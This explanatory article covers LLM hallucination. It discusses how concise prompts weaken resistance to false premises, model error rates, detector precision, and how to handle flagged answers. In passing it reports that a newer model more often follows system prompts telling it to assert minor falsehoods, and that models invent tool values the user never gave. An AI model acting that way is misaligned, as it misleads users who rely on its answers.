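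Three judge models voted on each answer. If the question had a false premise, an answer passed if it rejected the premise or denied knowledge of the event. If the question was sensible and only the satirical answer was false, any other answer passed, so the score measures resistance to satire rather than accuracy. For example, the judges' instructions include a question about the second most common cause of death in the United States, with "Yoga" as the satirical answer. "Stroke" would pass, although the right answer is cancer.

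Concise prompts significantly lowered the scores of 11 of the 17 models. Gemini 1.5 Pro's score fell the most, from 84% to 64%, so its failure rate more than doubled. GPT-4o's score fell from 74% to 63%. The change was also significant for all three Claude models, but not for GPT-4o mini, Gemini 2.0 Flash or Llama 3.3 70B.

### Possible explanations for the drop

*Good answers are not necessarily factual answers*, Giskard's own report on the results (Dora, 2025), suggests that a good rebuttal needs space, so a model that must be brief has to choose between a short false answer and an unhelpful rejection of the question.

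Lack of space can't be the whole explanation, because the seven-word answer "No country has announced such a plan" would have passed. The concise prompts may imply that the user wants only a name or a date. None of them offered "I don't know" as an acceptable reply, an option that greatly reduced confident errors in Kim and colleagues' experiment. Adding it to a concise prompt might recover some of the loss, but Giskard did not test this.

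The scoring may also exaggerate the effect. A long answer has more room for a caveat that leads the judge models to pass it, even if it repeats much of the satirical story. The judges were GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Pro and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which were also tested.

Another possibility is that the concise prompts came with harder questions. The analysis covers 446 concise samples and 430 neutral ones, which add up to the 876 satirical samples in the public dataset, so the two groups may not contain the same questions. Harder questions probably aren't the main cause, since six models showed no significant drop on the same split.

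Berenstein (2025), in *Phare LLM benchmark V2*, extended Giskard's tests to reasoning models and newer flagships such as GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro. The newest flagships showed no statistically significant improvement in factuality over their predecessors from 18 months earlier. Reasoning models were better at rejecting false claims that users stated outright, but no better at noticing false premises inside questions. Berenstein does not report a new comparison of neutral and concise prompts, so the evidence on brevity comes from models released by early 2025.

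Results from 2026 are more encouraging for systems that give the model a source text. In *Prompt Design at Scale* (2026), five models received 5,760 questions about facts missing from the supplied text and never invented an answer. When a question contained a false premise, the models directly agreed with it usually 3% of the time or less, and at most 8.3% in any condition. These tests varied the format and length of the prompt, not the length of the reply, so they don't show whether asking for short answers would have changed the results.

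### Brevity on other tasks

Brevity can also improve accuracy. Hakim (2026), in *Brevity Constraints Reverse Performance Hierarchies in Language Models*, limited replies to 50 words on math problems and 10 words on reading comprehension. Large models' accuracy rose 26 points, from about 40% to 66%, while small models' accuracy fell 3 points.

However, Hakim tested this on only 115 of the 1,485 problems, chosen because large models had done worse on them than small ones. Some of these low scores were probably bad luck with the original prompt, so almost any new prompt might have raised them. The benefit also varied by task, and on BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions about passages, the word limit slightly increased the large models' disadvantage. Prompts that allowed only the final answer reduced accuracy for both large and small models, so a developer should treat "be brief" and "give only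 the answer" as different instructions.

Short questions don't cause the problem either. *The Curious Case of Factual (Mis)Alignment between LLMs' Short- and Long-Form Answers* (2025) found that models were consistently more accurate when asked five questions separately than when asked the same five in one long query.

A developer who tests a concise prompt with an automatic checker may also see an improvement that isn't real. *Retrieval Augmented Generation Compositionality* (2026) rescored 150 answers with a judge that flags claims the retrieved text doesn't support. Shorter answers tended to score better, partly because they contain fewer claims for the judge to reject. The correlation between length and score was −0.56 on SQuAD 2.0, but only about −0.25 on two sets of questions that combine facts from several passages. A fair comparison should therefore score whether the main claim is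 right, whatever else the answer contains.

Some tools that models call, such as a restaurant search, have fields that accept only a name or a number, so the model can't express doubt. In an example from Le Jeune and colleagues, a user wants Argentinian restaurants within 2.8 kilometers of Kumbo, a town in Cameroon, and the tool requires coordinates. The example answer gives a point roughly 260 kilometers from the town. Models also tended to invent a value when the user had left one out. A tool that accepts "unknown", or lets the model ask the user, would give the model an alternative to guessing.

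### Errors in real conversations

Benchmark questions are usually tidier than the messages people send to chatbots. Ren, Gruhlke and Lauscher (2025), in *Detecting Hallucinations in Authentic LLM-Human Interactions*, built a dataset called AuthenHallu from 400 real conversations with 25 models. Each conversation had two questions and two replies. The researchers left out creative writing and code, and people labeled all 800 replies.

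They found hallucinations in 251 replies, or 31.4%. The rate was 60% for math problems and for questions about dates and times. The conversations took place between April and August 2023, so these figures should not be used as current error rates. The definition of hallucination was also broad. Only 157 of the 251 errors contradicted known facts, while 85 conflicted with the user's request and 9 with other text in the conversation.

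Ren and colleagues then had six open models judge the replies without worked examples or outside evidence. The false-alarm rates below are calculated from their results.

| Judge model | Hallucinations caught | Warnings that were correct | Right replies flagged | F1, reply alone | F1, with previous turn |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 28% | 62% | 8% | 0.385 | 0.367 |
| Gemma-3-27B | 72% | 54% | 28% | 0.617 | 0.601 |
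| Qwen-2.5-7B | 50% | 54% | 19% | 0.518 | 0.502 |
| Qwen-3-32B | 65% | 63% | 17% | 0.639 | 0.643 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 49% | 54% | 19% | 0.516 | 0.481 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 46% | 57% | 16% | 0.508 | 0.485 |

Flagging every reply would give an F1 of 0.48, so several of these judges were barely useful, and Mistral-7B scored below that baseline. The task was also hard for people. When three annotators labeled the same 200 conversations, the average F1 between pairs of them was 0.74, which makes the best judge's 0.64 look less poor. A majority vote of several judges did not beat Qwen-3-32B alone, probably because the models tended to make the same mistakes.

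Adding the previous turn raised F1 for only one of the six models. With it, Qwen-3-32B gave 24 fewer false alarms but missed 10 more hallucinations, and Llama-3.1-8B gave 31 more correct warnings but 133 more false alarms. The F1 scores understate the effect on follow-up replies because half the replies in each score were first replies, which the models judged alone in both tests.

This result is weak evidence against using the previous turn to check short follow-up answers. The replies averaged 134 tokens, and most could be understood without the previous turn, unlike a reply such as "Nine". Only nine errors conflicted with the conversation, too few to show whether including the previous turn helps detect them. Rewriting a short reply as a full statement before checking it is still the safer design.

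### Error rates of current models

Tests of current models usually report accuracy, which doesn't separate wrong answers from refusals, even though refusals don't need a detector. Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, released in October 2026, separates the two. It tests factual recall in areas such as law, health and business. Its net score is the percentage of right answers minus the percentage of wrong ones.

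Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 had the best result, with 79% right and a net score of 67. That implies that about 12% of its answers were wrong and that it declined or only partly answered the remaining 9%. The same results give three different error rates:

| Measure | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong answers as a share of all questions | 12 ÷ 100 | 12% |
| Wrong answers as a share of right and wrong answers | 12 ÷ (79 + 12) | 13% |
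| Artificial Analysis's "hallucination rate" | 12 ÷ (12 + 9) | 57% |

The "hallucination rate" measures how often a model gives a wrong answer instead of declining, counting only the questions it did not answer correctly. It does not measure how often a user will see a wrong answer. Gemini 4 Carbon had the lowest rate, at 4%, and a small model called LFM3-1.7B had one of the next lowest, at 8%. If a small model with a rate of 8% answered only 5% of questions correctly, it would give wrong answers to 7.6% of all questions, so about 60% of its answers would be wrong.

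A model can be the most accurate without being the most cautious. According to *Behold Mythos!*, the earlier Claude Fable 5 ranked first for accuracy on AA-Omniscience but fifteenth for avoiding wrong answers when it didn't know the right one.

SimpleQA Verified is another common test. Haas, Yona and colleagues (2025) made it by removing wrong labels and near-duplicate questions from SimpleQA, which left 1,000 questions. Google DeepMind (2025) reported that accuracy on it rose from 54.5% with Gemini 2.5 Pro to 72.1% with Gemini 3 Pro. Anthropic's Mythos Preview scored 70.2%, according to *Honesty & Hallucinations*, a summary of the model's system card.

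The remaining 28% to 30% of questions can include both refusals and wrong answers, and the prompt affects the proportion of each. Epoch AI's *SimpleQA Verified* page describes runs in which the prompt includes the line "This is a guessing game, not a test." Encouraging guesses is a reasonable way to measure what a model can recall, but a deployed system should not do it. The results also can't show how often the model would have declined to answer under an ordinary prompt.

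AIgazine describes tests from OpenAI's GPT-5.2 system card that used more typical requests, designed to resemble ChatGPT conversations. With GPT-5.2 Thinking, 5.8% of responses contained at least one major error, but 0.8% of individual claims were wrong. A long response contains many claims, so it has more chances to include an error. Neither figure gives the error rate for short answers, which depends on what users ask.

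Published figures may also come from settings that a deployer doesn't use. Fortune (2026) quotes a note in OpenAI's announcement of GPT-6 Astra: "Evaluation scores are the maximum at any effort." A deployer who chooses a lower effort setting to save time may get worse results. Anka Reuel and Mike Hardy, researchers at Stanford, told Fortune that the model's system card does not always properly explain how OpenAI ran its tests.

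### Why most flags can be false

The error rate determines how useful a detector's warnings are. Suppose a system gives 10,000 answers, of which 500 are wrong. A detector that catches 95% of wrong answers and falsely flags 10% of right ones produces these results:

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong answers | 475 | 25 | 500 |
| Right answers | 950 | 8,550 | 9,500 |
| Total | 1,425 | 8,575 | 10,000 |

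Two flags in three are false, even though the detector is much better than most of those in published tests. The reason is that right answers outnumber wrong ones by 19 to 1, so a small share of them is still a large number. If r is the error rate, c the share of errors caught and f the false-alarm rate, then

share of flags that are correct = r × c ÷ (r × c + (1 − r) × f)

The same detector looks very different at other error rates:

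| Error rate | Correct flags | False flags | Share of flags that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 95 | 990 | 9% |
| 5% | 475 | 950 | 33% |
| 12% | 1,140 | 880 | 56% |
| 31% | 2,945 | 690 | 81% |

Test sets with many errors can make a detector look more precise than it will be in use. On AuthenHallu, 63% of Qwen-3-32B's warnings were correct. If it caught the same share of errors and had the same false-alarm rate on traffic with 5% errors, only about 17% of its warnings would be correct.

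As models improve, a larger share of a detector's flags will be wrong unless its false-alarm rate also falls. If a model gets 5% of its answers wrong, a detector that catches 95% of those errors needs a false-alarm rate of 5% for half its flags to be correct. If the model's error rate drops to 1%, the same detector needs a false-alarm rate just below 1%.

The flags are still informative. In the 5% example, one in three flagged answers is wrong, compared with one in 343 unflagged answers. The system can give flagged answers more attention, but it shouldn't treat a flag as proof of an error.

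### Signals, calls and delay

The choice of detector depends on what developers can get from the model. If they run an open model on their own computers, they can read everything, including hidden states. With a hosted model, they always get the text, but may not get token probabilities and usually can't read hidden states. Access can differ between models from the same provider, so developers should check it for each model before choosing a method.

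| Method | What it needs | Extra work for each answer |
|---|---|---|
| Stated confidence | text | a few more words, or one more call |
| Token probability | probabilities | almost none |
| Probe | hidden states | a short calculation |
| Semantic entropy | several samples | ten answers and up to 90 entailment checks |
| Check against a supplied passage | text and passage | one call, or two if the reply needs rewriting |
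| Search and check | text and a search system | a search and at least one call |

More model calls don't always mean a longer wait. A system can request ten samples at the same time, so the wait may be little longer than for one answer, but the system still pays for all ten. A search followed by a check has to run in sequence, so the user waits for both. For a one-word answer, either method can easily cost more than generating the answer.

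A developer who cannot access a hosted model's hidden states can still use Obeso and colleagues' method of probing an open model that reads the same text.

Token probabilities may be less reliable for detecting hallucinations in reasoning models. Once the written reasoning concludes that the answer is "1912", the model may give "1912" a probability close to 1 in its final answer, even if other years were also likely a few lines earlier. A developer with access to these probabilities should test whether they still separate right answers from wrong ones.

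Some companies also sell groundedness checks, which judge whether a supplied text supports a reply. These save developers from building their own, but like other methods that compare a reply with a passage, they have trouble with replies such as "Yes" and "Nine". Before relying on such a product, a developer should test it on real follow-up questions, once with the bare reply and once with the reply rewritten as a full statement. If the verdicts differ, the system needs the rewriting step.

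### What to do with a flagged answer

The simplest response is to withhold every flagged answer. In the example with 500 errors, users then see only 25 wrong answers, but they also lose 950 right ones. Real detectors can remove a much larger share of the right answers. On SimpleQA, Obeso and colleagues' probes removed roughly half or more.

Looking up the flagged answers can recover many of these losses. Suppose a search-based check catches 80% of the wrong answers it receives and wrongly rejects 10% of the right ones. If a person reviews the flagged answers instead, suppose each review takes two minutes.

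| Response to 1,425 flags | Wrong answers users see | Right answers withheld | Extra work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ignore them | 500 | 0 | none |
| Withhold all | 25 | 950 | none |
| Look up, then withhold failures | 120 | 95 | 1,425 searches and checks |
| Send to a person | 25, plus any the reviewer misses | any the reviewer wrongly rejects | 47.5 hours |

Looking up flagged answers lets more errors through than withholding them, because the lookup clears 95 wrong answers that the detector had flagged, but it also saves 855 right answers from being withheld. It runs on only 14% of the traffic, so it costs far less than searching for every answer. The real benefit may be smaller, because the detector is more likely to flag answers about obscure subjects, and searches are more likely to fail on those subjects.

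The costs of errors determine which response is best. Let p be the probability that an answer is wrong, L the cost of giving a user a wrong answer, and V the value of giving a right one. Withholding is worthwhile when

p × L > (1 − p) × V, which means p > V ÷ (V + L)

If a wrong answer does nine times as much harm as a right one does good, the system should withhold answers with more than a 10% chance of being wrong.

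A lookup or a human review costs something for every flag, whether or not the answer is wrong. If it costs k and stops a share s of the wrong answers, it is worthwhile when

p > k ÷ (s × L)

as long as it rarely rejects right answers. For example, if a lookup costs 1 cent and stops 80% of errors, and a wrong answer about a shop's opening hours costs the business 50 cents on average, the lookup pays for itself when p is above 2.5%. A human review that costs $1 never would. If a wrong answer costs $50, a reviewer who stops 95% of errors is worthwhile when p is above about 2%.

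Both rules need calibrated probabilities. If the detector's scores aren't calibrated, a developer can measure the error rate among flagged answers and use that rate as p for every flagged answer.

### Setting a cutoff and checking it again

A cutoff from a published study is unlikely to suit another system, since the questions, prompt and model all affect the scores. A developer can set a cutoff for their own system in four steps.

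1. Draw a random sample of real questions and answers, and have people label each answer right, wrong or a refusal.
2. Choose an acceptable false-alarm rate. For 10%, place the cutoff at the suspicion score that only 10% of right answers exceed.
3. Measure the share of errors caught, and the false-alarm rate, on labeled answers that played no part in choosing the cutoff.
4. Repeat the measurement for each common kind of answer, such as dates, "Yes" or "No", and replies to follow-up questions.

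The sample must include answers that the detector did not flag. Labeling only flagged answers would reveal the false alarms but none of the missed errors.

Estimating the share of errors a detector catches takes many labeled answers, because errors are rare. At a 5% error rate, 2,000 answers contain about 100 errors. If the detector catches 95 of them, its true catch rate is probably between about 90% and 99%. With 400 answers and 20 errors, catching 19 would be consistent with a true catch rate below 80%.

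A model update can make a detector's cutoff wrong even if the detector stays the same. Anthropic reports that Mythos 5.1 declines factual questions less often than Mythos 5 and gives both more right and more wrong answers. The detector would then have to check answers to some questions that the older model harmlessly declined. Mythos 5.1 also more often follows system prompts that tell it to assert minor falsehoods, so the same prompt can have different effects after an update.

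Newer versions don't always make fewer errors. In OpenAI figures reported by AIgazine, the share of responses with a major error rose from 7.3% with GPT-5 Thinking to 8.8% with GPT-5.1 Thinking, then fell to 5.8% with GPT-5.2 Thinking. Berenstein recommends continued monitoring as providers update their models.

The share of answers flagged gives an early warning that needs no labels. In the example, if an update raised the scores of right answers so that 15% of them exceeded the cutoff instead of 10%, false alarms would rise from 950 to 1,425 and the share flagged would rise from 14.25% to 19%. However, the share would not rise if the detector missed more errors, so the developer should also run a fixed set of questions through each new version and label the new answers. The same check makes sense after a change to the temperature or the system prompt, especially if the new prompt requires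 shorter replies.

### Showing doubt to users

A system can show a flagged answer with a warning instead of withholding it. The user still sees the 950 right answers and can decide whether to check. This suits questions where checking is easy and a mistake does little harm. It also fits Yona and colleagues' argument for hedging.

The wording of a flag should reflect how often flagged answers are wrong. "This answer may be wrong" applies to every answer a model gives. "About one in three answers with this mark is wrong" is much more informative, but only if the developer has measured that rate on the system's own traffic. At that rate, a label of "probably false" would be wrong two times in three, and users who noticed might learn to ignore it.

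A warning that a short answer may be wrong can be longer than the answer itself, and a system prompt instruction to be concise may discourage the model from including one. The software can avoid both problems by adding a mark or a "check this" link outside the model's reply.

Some indirect evidence suggests that users may not reward doubt. Dora points out that the models people prefer on LMArena, a site where users pick the better of two models' answers, are not necessarily those that best resist hallucination. In the later tests, Berenstein found that LMArena ratings strongly predicted factual accuracy but were almost unrelated to resistance to false premises. Berenstein suggests that people may prefer models that don't contradict them.

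Those ratings concern whole answers from different models, so they can't show how people respond to a warning beside a short answer. A developer can test that by showing the warning to a random half of users and recording how often each group checks a flagged answer, accepts a wrong one or rejects a right one. User satisfaction alone would be a poor measure, because users can be pleased with a confident wrong answer if they never discover the mistake.
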